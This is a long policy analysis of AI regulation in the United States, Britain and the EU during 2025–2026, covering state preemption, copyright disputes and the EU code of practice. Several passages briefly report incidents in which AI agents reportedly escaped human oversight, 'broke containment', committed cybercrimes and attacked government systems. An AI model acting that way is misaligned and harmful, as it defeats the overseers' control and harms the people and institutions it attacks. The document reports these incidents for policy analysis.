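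In both cases Blackburn offered a federal replacement. Large frontier developers would have to write and follow protocols against catastrophic risk and report to the Department of Homeland Security. No one could deploy an advanced system without first taking part in a federal evaluation programme, which would study loss of control among other dangers. In that respect her outline was stricter than the amended RAISE Act. Blackburn therefore had some concern about catastrophic risk, but it was not her reason for acting in July 2025.

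### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters of the moratorium tried again in November 2025, this time by seeking to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. More than 250 organisations, including parents' groups, unions, artists and environmentalists, signed a letter against the plan, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025). Bannon, Hawley and Paul also opposed it, and Congress again declined to adopt it.

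On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365. He told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Senators had refused to approve much the same financial pressure in July. Trump also directed his staff to draft a law that would preempt conflicting state rules.

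A president can threaten states with lawsuits and withhold some grants, but cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, made this point repeatedly during the following year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act anyway.

The threat worked better in Colorado, whose 2024 AI Act required companies to guard against discrimination in important decisions about people. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued. Before any court had ruled, legislators rewrote the law to rely mainly on notices to the public, and Governor Jared Polis signed the new version on 14 May 2026. EPIC said the rewrite removed many important safety and testing requirements. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would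 partly preempt a law like Colorado's, and EPIC told the commission that it lacked the authority. The administration's campaign therefore did the most damage to a civil-rights law, while the frontier laws lasted longer. This case counts against the view that concern about bias pushes out concern about catastrophe.

### One rulebook or fifty

In March 2026 the White House published four pages of recommendations to Congress, *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in place of "fifty discordant ones". States could still decide where to allow data centres and which AI tools their own agencies buy. But they "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" or penalise developers when somebody else uses a model to break the law, PBS reports.

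The framework had separate sections on child protection and intellectual property, two of the interests that had helped defeat the moratorium. For frontier models, it recommended that security agencies understand what the models can do and plan for any national security concerns, in consultation with developers. The White House proposed no duties for developers, and PBS notes that it did not address out-of-control AI agents.

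Both sides claimed to be the responsible one, though defenders of state laws used the word more. Nashville Scene reports that Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's Republican attorney general, said a moratorium would leave Americans with "no guarantees" that Big Tech would be responsible with its power. After the July vote, the Californian state senator Josh Becker told The Markup (2025) that it preserved "the responsible development of AI", while Markey looked forward to "responsible guardrails". The Council for Innovation Promotion, which defends intellectual property rights, wanted states free to write "responsible AI policy". In March 2026 House Democrats put the word in the title of a bill, the Guaranteeing and Upholding Americans' Right to Decide Responsible AI Laws and Standards (GUARDRAILS) Act, which Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* describes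 as protecting the states' power to regulate.

These speakers used "responsible" to mean answerable to a government, and the most readily available one was the state. They could agree on this without agreeing on what state laws should contain. The word worked as a coalition magnet because the coalition only had to defeat federal limits, not draft a bill together.

Supporters of preemption preferred to talk about uniformity, dominance and "one federal rulebook", the phrase Blackburn used in *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They argue that complying with different rules in every state is expensive, that AI is sold across state lines, and that Congress should decide a national question. This is a respectable argument for frontier models, because a developer trains a model once and releases it everywhere, so one state's rules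 can in effect bind the whole country.

State laws on frontier models varied less than the White House implied, however, because New York had deliberately aligned its law with California's. The 2025 moratorium offered no federal rules to replace state laws. Blackburn's draft better illustrates the case for uniformity because it would at least replace the state rules it removed.

### Bans aimed at frontier laws

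The administration also opposed frontier AI laws in Republican states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, sponsored a frontier AI bill in 2026. The White House called it "unfixable" in a letter, and the bill died in the Utah Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then unseated a state senator. Many factors affect local races, but opposing the White House on AI evidently did not keep him from winning.

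In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft federal law that would have preempted state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". More than 130 civil-society groups, including Public Citizen and Common Cause, also wrote against it, according to Demand Progress.

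The same two members then introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act. One clause would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about risk. States would keep their generally applicable laws, protections for minors, rules for businesses and people who use AI, and control over their own purchases.

This is close to the narrower ban that Transformer had imagined. The groups whose objections defeated the moratorium would mostly keep their state laws, while the three areas closed to the states are the ones a frontier law usually covers. It is debatable whether the word "new" would spare the existing laws in California and New York. One important difference from Transformer's hypothetical is that the bill would replace the state duties with federal ones. Congress had not passed it by December 2026,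 so nobody yet knows whether Transformer's prediction was right.

### The letter of 16 September 2026

Twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders about a federal framework in September. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they said that the most advanced AI systems pose "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They made three demands:

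- The government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent evaluators should examine both the models and the way companies develop them, and companies should have no choice about it.
- Congress should set a floor, a minimum that states may exceed, and should not trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones.

Eight of the twenty had also signed the Demand Progress letter of May 2025, counting Demand Progress and its campaigning arm as one. The two letters discuss AI in very different terms.

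| | May 2025, to Congress | September 2026, to the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| **Main request** | Drop the ten-year moratorium | Pass binding federal rules and let states go further |
| **Main harms** | Discrimination, harm to children, deepfakes, biased medical decisions | Models that escape oversight, cybercrime by AI, existential risk |
| **Catastrophic risk** | Part of one sentence | The reason for writing |
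| **Child safety** | Among the first examples | A few words near the end |
| **The word "responsible"** | In the opening sentence | Only in ARI's name |
| **Signatories** | More than 140 organisations | 20 organisations and five individuals |

Several signatories are not known as AI safety advocates. Consumer Reports tests consumer products, Common Cause campaigns for clean government, and the Institute for Family Studies is a conservative research group. They signed alongside the Future of Life Institute and Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the most pessimistic organisations in AI safety.

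Consumer Reports and Common Cause signed a letter that contains the word "existential", so they did not need a vague or soothing label to join. But the letter also gave them reasons from their own fields. It states that technology companies cannot set their own rules for the safety of their products, a complaint that a consumer group could make about almost any industry.

The Leadership Conference, EPIC and the Center for Democracy and Technology all signed the May 2025 letter but not the September 2026 one. No union signed the second letter, including the American Federation of Musicians and Actors' Equity. The News/Media Alliance and the AI companies signed neither. A missing signature is weak evidence of a group's position, because the organisers may never have asked it to sign, and EPIC was still fighting preemption elsewhere. The simplest explanation is that the first letter defended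 laws that protected these groups' own members, while the second did not cover discrimination, wages or copyright. Safety advocates had helped musicians to keep the ELVIS Act, but the musicians did not sign when safety advocates later needed support for rules on frontier models.

### What the incidents of summer 2026 changed

The September signatories explained their timing by citing "this summer's wave of multi-agent AI incidents" and accounts from several whistleblowers. They said that models had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. They were probably referring in part to the swarm of OpenAI agents that Amodei had described in his essay four days earlier.

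On 24 September the attorneys general of more than 20 states asked Congress for federal oversight of safety testing and for international cooperation to pace AI's progress. They cited the recent incidents, including reports involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, said that reports of AI agents "breaking containment" had shocked the nation, according to ABC News' *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI, warn of risks* (2026). This request is stronger evidence of the incidents' effect than the advocates' letter, because the attorneys general have no long-standing commitment to the subject. The letter alone would prove little, since advocates always look for recent events that suit their case.

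The attorneys general had written to Congress in earlier years, mainly about harm to children, so the new letter suggests that events changed their concerns. Forty attorneys general had opposed the moratorium, while those who signed in September were almost all Democrats and did not include Tennessee's Skrmetti. The two groups are not directly comparable, because opposing the moratorium is easier than demanding federal regulation. Still, concern about catastrophic risk drew a narrower group of officials than concern for children and singers had.

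Events explain the change in subject better than labels do. ARI had the same name in May 2025 and September 2026, but the evidence it could cite had changed. Child-safety groups could already cite particular chatbots and children in 2025, while anyone warning about escaped models had to describe something that had not yet happened.

There are other candidates, though. The heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown in the same week as the letter, which made the concern respectable to people who distrust activists. Before that, on 8 September, more than two dozen groups from left and right had asked the White House to release its voluntary AI security framework (Gold 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

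It is harder to show that the incidents changed any legislation. Obernolte and Trahan published their first draft in June, before the incidents that the letter cites. On 19 November Trahan published a new outline of the FRONTIER Act with what she called "floor preemption", under which a state law would stand only if it protected people better than the federal one. This was the letter's third demand, but it is also what one would expect from a Democrat whose party had just won both chambers. No public record shows whether the letter or the election persuaded her.

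In early December, House Democrats and one House Republican announced an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, the first in Congress to focus on the risks of advanced AI, Newsweek reports. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan wants a joint committee modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy after 1946. Meanwhile, technology companies, led by their trade association CCIA, were still asking for a single rulebook, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

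After nineteen months of argument, no federal statute limited state AI laws. A federal floor would probably protect SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but someone would have to decide whether a given state law is "more protective" than the federal one. A state law that requires faster incident reports but sets smaller fines could be judged either way. If the bill leaves the question to judges, companies will be able to litigate it state by state.

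## The United Kingdom: how a frontier AI bill became tied to copyright

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By December 2026 the government had still not introduced a bill. One reported reason is its dispute with musicians, film-makers and newspapers over AI training data, which makes Britain the strongest example for the view that copyright draws policymakers' attention away from catastrophic risk.

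### The short bill

Labour became less definite about AI legislation as soon as it took office. The July 2024 King's Speech, in which the monarch read out the government's plans for new laws, said only that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. Jones (2026), in *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*, calls this wording more tentative than the manifesto's.

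Ministers initially planned a short bill on large language models such as ChatGPT, according to TechMarketView's *UK government delays AI regulation* (2025). To reduce existential risks, it would have required companies to submit their models to the government's AI Safety Institute for testing. Ministers had planned to act within months of taking office.

The testing duty mattered because the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, depends on the companies' goodwill. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see a new model before release, or that anyone will act if its assessment differs from the company's.

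TechMarketView reports that ministers first delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. Copyright had little to do with this delay. Ministers feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies, and that scrutiny of American firms would damage relations with Washington. The government's refusal to sign the Paris summit statement in February 2025 fits this explanation.

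### The fight over training data

In December 2024 the government opened a two-month consultation on copyright. It preferred to let AI developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. British law has no general fair-use defence like the American one, and it exempts academic researchers who analyse copyrighted text but not companies that do so commercially. Technology companies, including Google's parent Alphabet, wanted an exemption with an opt-out.

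Copyright holders objected that this would leave enforcement to them. Photographers can mark their own websites as off limits, but not the copies of their pictures that other people have posted. Eric Fellner, who co-chairs Working Title Films, called the proposal an "existential threat" to the creative industries, using a phrase that safety advocates apply to threats to humanity. British newspapers campaigned under the slogan "Make It Fair" in February 2025, six weeks before the American publishers' ads, and more than 1,000 musicians released a silent album in protest.

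The dispute then came to dominate debate on the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mostly about other matters, such as digital identity and the sharing of customer data. Members of the House of Lords, led by the film director Beeban Kidron, amended the bill to require AI companies to disclose the copyrighted material they used. The House of Commons removed the amendment, and the Lords voted for new versions of it several times. The government insisted that the bill was the wrong place for the subject. The Lords gave way in June 2025, and the final Act contained no disclosure duty, but it required the government to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months.

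Parliament had by then spent months on copyright. The Data Bill contained no provisions on frontier models, so the copyright debate did not directly displace any.

### One "comprehensive" bill

In June 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, confirmed that he would introduce a "comprehensive" AI bill covering both safety and copyright in the next parliamentary session. TechMarketView put the resulting delay at a year or more. It attributed the wider scope largely to opposition to the copyright proposals, and this is the clearest evidence that the copyright dispute held up safety legislation.

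There was some sense in covering AI safety and copyright in one bill. Ministers had told the Lords that copyright did not belong in the Data Bill, and the combined bill gave them another place to address it. A short safety bill might also have grown, because peers who had attached a disclosure duty to a bill about customer data would probably have amended an AI bill too. But the testing duty now had to wait for an agreement on payment and consent for the use of copyrighted work, issues unrelated to whether a model was dangerous.

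No agreement followed. In March 2026 PYMNTS's *UK Government Delays Planned AI Copyright Reforms After Creative Industry Backlash* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that no option in the consultation had attracted strong support. One person who knew the government's plans said copyright would be "kicked down the road". Officials now expected no AI bill in the King's Speech that May, and perhaps no legislation until 2027. The report was mainly about copyright, however, and quoted no one saying that the safety provisions were ready and waiting.

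Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, published the report that the Act required on 18 March. In her statement to Parliament, Kendall (2026) acknowledged that the creative industries had overwhelmingly rejected the opt-out and said that the government no longer had a preferred option. She promised four pieces of work instead:

- a consultation on digital replicas of people's voices and likenesses;
- a taskforce on labelling AI-generated content;
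- a review of how creators can control the use of their work online;
- a working group on licensing for independent creators.

The government also decided against creating a new regulator for AI and copyright and, for now, against official oversight of transparency, according to SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright* (2026). So copyright holders had stopped the exemption but had not won the disclosure rules they wanted.

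Kendall ended by promising to make Britain the go-to country for "safe, responsible AI—the kind that lifts our economy". Here "responsible" means little more than beneficial. She did not mention the comprehensive bill that was supposed to settle both subjects.

The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 included bills touching on cybersecurity, health data, digital identity and facial recognition, but no AI bill. Keir Starmer, the prime minister, was in serious political trouble at the time, which may have made him reluctant to pursue a difficult new law.

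### What Parliament and ministers did next

By September Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer, and Parliament was paying far more attention to catastrophic risk than it had in 2024. AI agents had reportedly attacked government systems in Australia, the United States and Canada. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned because he thought AI companies were failing to "act responsibly", by which he meant that their products could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

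On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked Burnham to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, and backbench bills like this rarely become law without government support. Peers also called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*).

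The business committee's report followed on 18 November. It found that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI and listed ten gaps, none of which concerns copyright. For example, the government has no statutory power to examine models or stop a release, and nobody has to report incidents.

Copyright holders had begun to worry that ministers were neglecting their concerns. In July Kanishka Narayan became the first AI minister to sit in the Cabinet, which the trade publication World IP Review reported under the headline *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK's first Cabinet-level AI Minister*. Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which asks for a legal duty to disclose training data, passed 10,000 signatures. The government's reply in August referred to the review that Kendall had promised in March.

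In October, Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee for culture and media, complained more formally to the creative industries minister. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she asked which minister and department were now responsible for the subject, and when the consultation on digital replicas, due that summer, would open. She also wrote that Britain needed "a responsible AI framework" to give creators and audiences confidence. Her framework would protect artists, whereas Coxon's complaint was about human survival.

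On 19 October, ministers moved to legislate on part of the original subject by tabling an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a modest purpose, which is to help the government understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent more of them, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow.

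Smith (2026) reads the clause much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a critical comment piece. In her account, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refuse. The powers would work through supply chains. If an energy company used a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier and come under the bill.

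On Smith's reading, the clause would revive some of the short bill's testing duty, and ministers drafted it without settling anything about copyright. They tabled it so late that she expected only one real opportunity to debate it. She objected that this limited democratic scrutiny, but it also gave peers little chance to attach another copyright amendment.

On 30 November, Burnham warned that AI systems might soon build their successors without human control, and called for an international "Manchester Compact" on AI safety (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). He asked companies to be "transparent and responsible" and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluations. Here, "responsible" describes what the government hopes companies will do in the absence of a law.

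When MPs asked about a domestic AI bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hopes to reach agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027 but conceded that governments might have to act sooner. He also accepted that the cyber bill does not fully deal with the problem. There is no timetable for an AI bill.

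### Copyright law as a substitute for a safety law

Narayan has used copyright differently, as a reason why Britain does not need a frontier bill. At the Labour conference in the autumn, he said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because under its copyright law "it is currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model". He would therefore not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

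John Buyers, a lawyer quoted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), rightly said that Narayan was overstating the legal position. Developers may train on material they own or have licensed, and those who use other people's work without permission usually risk a lawsuit from the owner, not a criminal prosecution. The law still makes training in Britain expensive, which may well be enough to keep developers away.

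Even if Narayan were right about the law, the law would do little for safety, because the most advanced models come from the United States and China. Getty Images had to drop its training claim against Stability AI because it accepted that there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain. The rule Narayan relied on also does not limit what a model can do, so a developer with a licence for every book could lawfully train a model that helps people make biological weapons. The government proposed relaxing the rule in 2024, and Narayan would have lost his legal argument if musicians and publishers had not defeated the opt-out.

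### How much of the delay copyright explains

The government's reported reasons for having no bill changed over the 29 months between the 2024 King's Speech and December 2026.

| Period | What happened to the bill | Main reported reason | Could copyright explain the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **July 2024 to June 2025** | Ministers postponed the short bill | Staying in line with Washington and attracting AI companies | Hardly |
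| **June 2025 to May 2026** | The comprehensive bill replaced the short one, then missed the King's Speech | The copyright dispute | Yes, for up to 11 months |
| **May to December 2026** | Ministers offered no bill and no timetable | International agreement first, and access to American models | Only through Narayan's claim that copyright law already does the job |

Copyright can therefore explain at most a little over a third of the delay. Its share is probably smaller, because the worries about Washington and investment did not end in June 2025. If ministers already preferred to wait, a comprehensive bill had no downside for them and gave them a more respectable reason to delay than fear of President Trump.

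The best evidence on this point comes from after March 2026. Once Kendall had given up on a quick copyright settlement, ministers could have gone back to the short bill, which did not need one. They did not, and neither Burnham nor his business secretary has since blamed copyright. Ministers may nonetheless have avoided an AI bill partly because they dreaded another fight with Kidron and her allies. The late cyber amendment would be consistent with that, but nobody in government has given it as a reason.

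Even in the middle period, copyright holders did not gain what safety advocates lost, because neither group got a new law. AI companies did better. They avoided the testing duty for more than two years, although they did not get the exemption they wanted.

The wish to stay close to American companies explains more, because it was present at both the start and the end of the story. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a law on frontier AI. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also opposed the main provision of the short bill, a legal duty to have models independently tested before release. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that the answer was "not as easy" as passing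 a law. Officials also fear that a new regulator could lead the AI Security Institute to lose its early access to American systems.

Reynolds has a point about access, because Britain has no comparable general-purpose models of its own and needs foreign ones to find flaws in its software before attackers do, but the size of the risk is less clear. Smith cites GovAI research that found companies had delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the EU. The EU had its AI Act and Britain had no frontier law, so binding rules may make access somewhat worse, but a gap of four percentage points is much smaller than a complete loss of access. The comparison may understate the risk for Britain, because it is a smaller market than the EU and easier for companies to leave out.

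Reynolds is less convincing when he says that no single country could pass such a law. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied that Britain cannot slow down a laboratory in California but can decide what a company must do before it sells a model to British customers.

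## The European Union: the trustworthy AI guidelines and the code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains duties on both copyright and safety, and a code of practice published in 2025 gives each its own chapter. Copyright holders and safety advocates have therefore not had to fight over a single bill, as they did in Britain. The Act's stated purpose includes promoting "trustworthy" AI, a label close to "responsible AI". An earlier group of companies, scholars and campaigners had to agree on a single text about trustworthy AI, and that process weakened the text's treatment of catastrophic risk.

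### A label for the product

In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 people to a High-Level Expert Group on AI and asked them for ethics guidelines and policy recommendations. The group published a draft of the guidelines that December, received more than 500 comments, and released the final text on 8 April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust.

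"Responsible" usually describes how developers behave, while "trustworthy" describes whether other people can rely on what they make. "Trustworthy" is convenient for selling products, and the High-Level Expert Group on AI was open about this. Its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) proposed using ethics to develop "a unique brand of AI", and the group expected trust to lead more people to use AI.

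Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, called the label "conceptual nonsense" in a newspaper article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. He argued that only people can be trustworthy, and that an untrustworthy government with reliable AI will do harm more effectively. The final definition partly meets this objection, since AI that helps a government break the law is not "lawful" however well it works. But Metzinger is right that the label draws attention to the machine rather than its owner.

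In the same article he complained that the label was about developing future markets, with ethics debates serving as "elegant public decorations" for an investment strategy. Two years later he viewed the commercial idea more favorably, telling the German academic magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021) that the basic European approach was exactly right. He said Europe had already lost to China and the United States in some areas of technology, and ethically trustworthy products could be its selling point.

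### How the red lines disappeared

Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had to define "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, Metzinger and Bergmann held workshops and chose several, including research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring (officials' ratings of people's general conduct), automated facial identification, and AI systems that hide that they are AI.

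The list had already become milder before the public saw it. The law firm Freshfields noted that an earlier, leaked draft contained "Red Lines", a list of applications that "should not happen on EU-territory". The December draft instead listed "critical concerns", with a note that members disagreed about whether and how far these were concerns.

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
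|---|---|---|
| **Present uses such as citizen scoring** | "Critical concerns", replacing the leaked "Red Lines" | "Concerns" and "tensions" that developers should weigh and document |
| **Longer-term risks** | A subsection on artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and self-improving general AI | A short paragraph, with the examples in a footnote |
| **What the group agreed about longer-term risks** | Nothing, and it asked the public for views | That some members took the examples seriously and many thought them unrealistic |

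Metzinger blamed industry for the loss of the red lines. His slides for a European Parliament event, Metzinger (2019), list 23 members from companies, 19 from universities and ten from civil society, with only four philosophers among them. Klöver and Fanta include lobbying associations and count 26 industry representatives, half the group. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC told them that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology trade body Digitaleurope, had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. This account comes from people who lost the argument, but the leaked draft confirms that the group had a list of things to rule out and dropped it.

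### Who objected to the long-term risks

Industry does not seem to have been the main opponent of the passage on long-term risks. The December draft included an early warning about what AI companies now call recursive self-improvement. The group wrote that if a general AI built its own, more powerful successors, these might lose their alignment with human values even if the designers had put those values in carefully, because nothing guaranteed that the goals would survive the process. Members thought this very distant and very unlikely, but potentially harmful enough to deserve some research funding. Less than eight years later, Dario Amodei gave recursive self-improvement as a reason to slow the whole industry.

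Klöver and Fanta report that two academics in the group, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the concerns about catastrophic risk stayed in. If so, some of the strongest resistance came from people who cared about AI ethics and found these scenarios too far-fetched. Most claims about crowding out lack this kind of evidence of what caused a change in the text. But the threat doesn't show that bias or privacy took the place of catastrophe. Members disagreed about whether the danger was real, and because the group needed consensus, those who wanted the passage out could threaten to leave.

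Metzinger wrote that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks", and Klöver and Fanta wrote that the section disappeared completely. Both claims slightly overstate the change, given the paragraph and the footnote. Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, had worked with Metzinger on text that did not reach the final version. In his blog post *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), he shares Metzinger's disappointment and agrees with his remarks about ethical whitewashing.

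### In defence of the compromise

Metzinger himself made the best-known defence. He wrote that he was not proud of the compromise, but that it was still the best text in the world on its subject and that neither the United States nor China had anything comparable. Klöver and Fanta, who were otherwise critical, found it remarkably concrete. Under the guidelines, for example, developers should assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they build it.

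The group had also said in its draft that the guidelines were no substitute for regulation, and several of the dropped red lines later became law. The AI Act bans social scoring, restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, and requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine. It exempts military systems, so it does not restore the red line on autonomous weapons.

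The voluntary text did, however, take time away from binding rules. The group was also supposed to advise on legislation, but according to Klöver and Fanta it suspended that discussion in November 2018 because members feared that the ethics guidelines would be late. The delay lasted only some months, but it is one of the clearer cases in the label's history of voluntary guidelines crowding out work on legislation. It also fits Metzinger's charge of ethics washing, though worry about a deadline is a simpler explanation than a deliberate attempt to delay the law. When the Commission published its first plans for legislation in 2020, two of the group's ethics experts complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had kept the ideal of trustworthiness but removed crucial issues.

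### A code with three chapters

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Every company that provides one in the EU must document it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the few models with "systemic risk", meaning capabilities that could do harm on a very large scale, must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

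The code of practice explains how a company can meet these duties. Independent experts wrote it with comments from nearly 1,000 participants (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, they went through three drafts, missed a deadline in May 2025 and finished on 10 July. The Commission's announcement, which Sidley reproduces, describes "three separately authored chapters". The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and the one on safety and security is for the few with systemic-risk models.

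Both of the disputed chapters changed during drafting:

- **Copyright.** The third draft, of March 2025, asked companies to make reasonable efforts to find out whether data they obtained from others had been collected in line with owners' opt-outs. The final chapter has no such measure. It still tells companies to honour opt-outs when they copy web pages themselves, avoid piracy sites, limit outputs that infringe copyright and give owners somewhere to complain.
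- **Safety and security.** The third draft took large-scale discrimination off the list of risks that every provider of a systemic-risk model had to assess, and made it one for companies to consider. Four risks stayed on the compulsory list and are in the final chapter: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

Companies had pressed hard for a lighter text. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and concludes that large technology companies successfully weakened the code. Both changes suited them. But the editing weakened the treatment of discrimination more than that of catastrophic risk, although the Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. This is the code's clearest sign of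 one concern losing ground while another held it, and the civil-liberties groups were on the losing side. It doesn't prove that one concern was traded for the other, because the drafters may have thought that discrimination has little to do with how powerful a model is.

### Why rights holders rejected it

In March 2025 a coalition of authors, performers and other rights holders wrote that the third draft of the code undermined the AI Act and broke EU law, adding "we cannot support it" (STM's *Joint statement on the third draft*). Fortune (2025) reported that news, film and music organisations were among the critics. On 30 July, after the final text appeared, a similar coalition said its detailed work in the consultation had failed to change anything central. IFPI, the record industry's international body, published the statement, which also covers the Commission's guidelines and the official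 form for summarising training data (*Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders*, 2025).

Existing law helps explain their anger. A 2019 EU directive already allows companies to copy works for text and data mining unless the owner opts out, which is roughly the rule that British musicians were fighting to prevent. European rights holders had failed to stop it, so they wanted the AI Act to give them the means to enforce an opt-out, which an owner can't do without knowing who used which works. The European Publishers Council, which published the same July statement, rejects the claim that the summary form will provide "sufficient" transparency and calls this a betrayal of the Act's objectives.

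Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, defended the code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and aligned with their needs, according to IAPP. She was addressing the companies she hoped would sign. A publisher could cite the same statement to complain that AI companies had too much influence over the code.

Most of the companies signed the code. The European Commission lists 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules. Meta did not sign. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies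 to sign.

### Did separate chapters protect safety?

xAI's choice is the best evidence that they did. Faced with one indivisible code, the company would have had to accept the copyright rules or reject the safety rules with them. Separate chapters let it commit itself on catastrophic risk while it kept its objections on copyright. The same design also lets a company pick the chapter that costs it least, which is presumably not what rights holders had in mind.

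The separate authors also mattered. In the 2018 expert group, a few members could threaten to withdraw from a document that carried all their names. The rights holders in 2025 were consulted on the code but did not have to approve it, so their refusal could not stop the safety chapter. The two chapters came out on the same day.

Separating the chapters may still have helped less than setting a deadline. Under the AI Act, the duties would begin on 2 August 2025 with or without a code, so nobody could gain much by delaying a chapter. British ministers had neither a law nor a date when they decided to put safety and copyright in one bill. A British government that copied the EU's chapters without its deadline might well have waited just as long. Safety advocates also got a usable chapter partly because the Commission published the copyright chapter despite objections from the people it was meant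 to benefit.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, but for models on the market before August 2025 it has to wait until 2027. Its AI Office can now demand information, test models, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the office can fine a company for a misleading answer (the German news site KIberblick (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

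Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. Officials pursued safety and copyright at the same time. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including firms that had not published the required summary of their training data. The copyright rules apply to many more companies, and Virkkunen said the office had already been in close contact with some of the leading developers about safety, so the larger number does not mean that copyright took priority.

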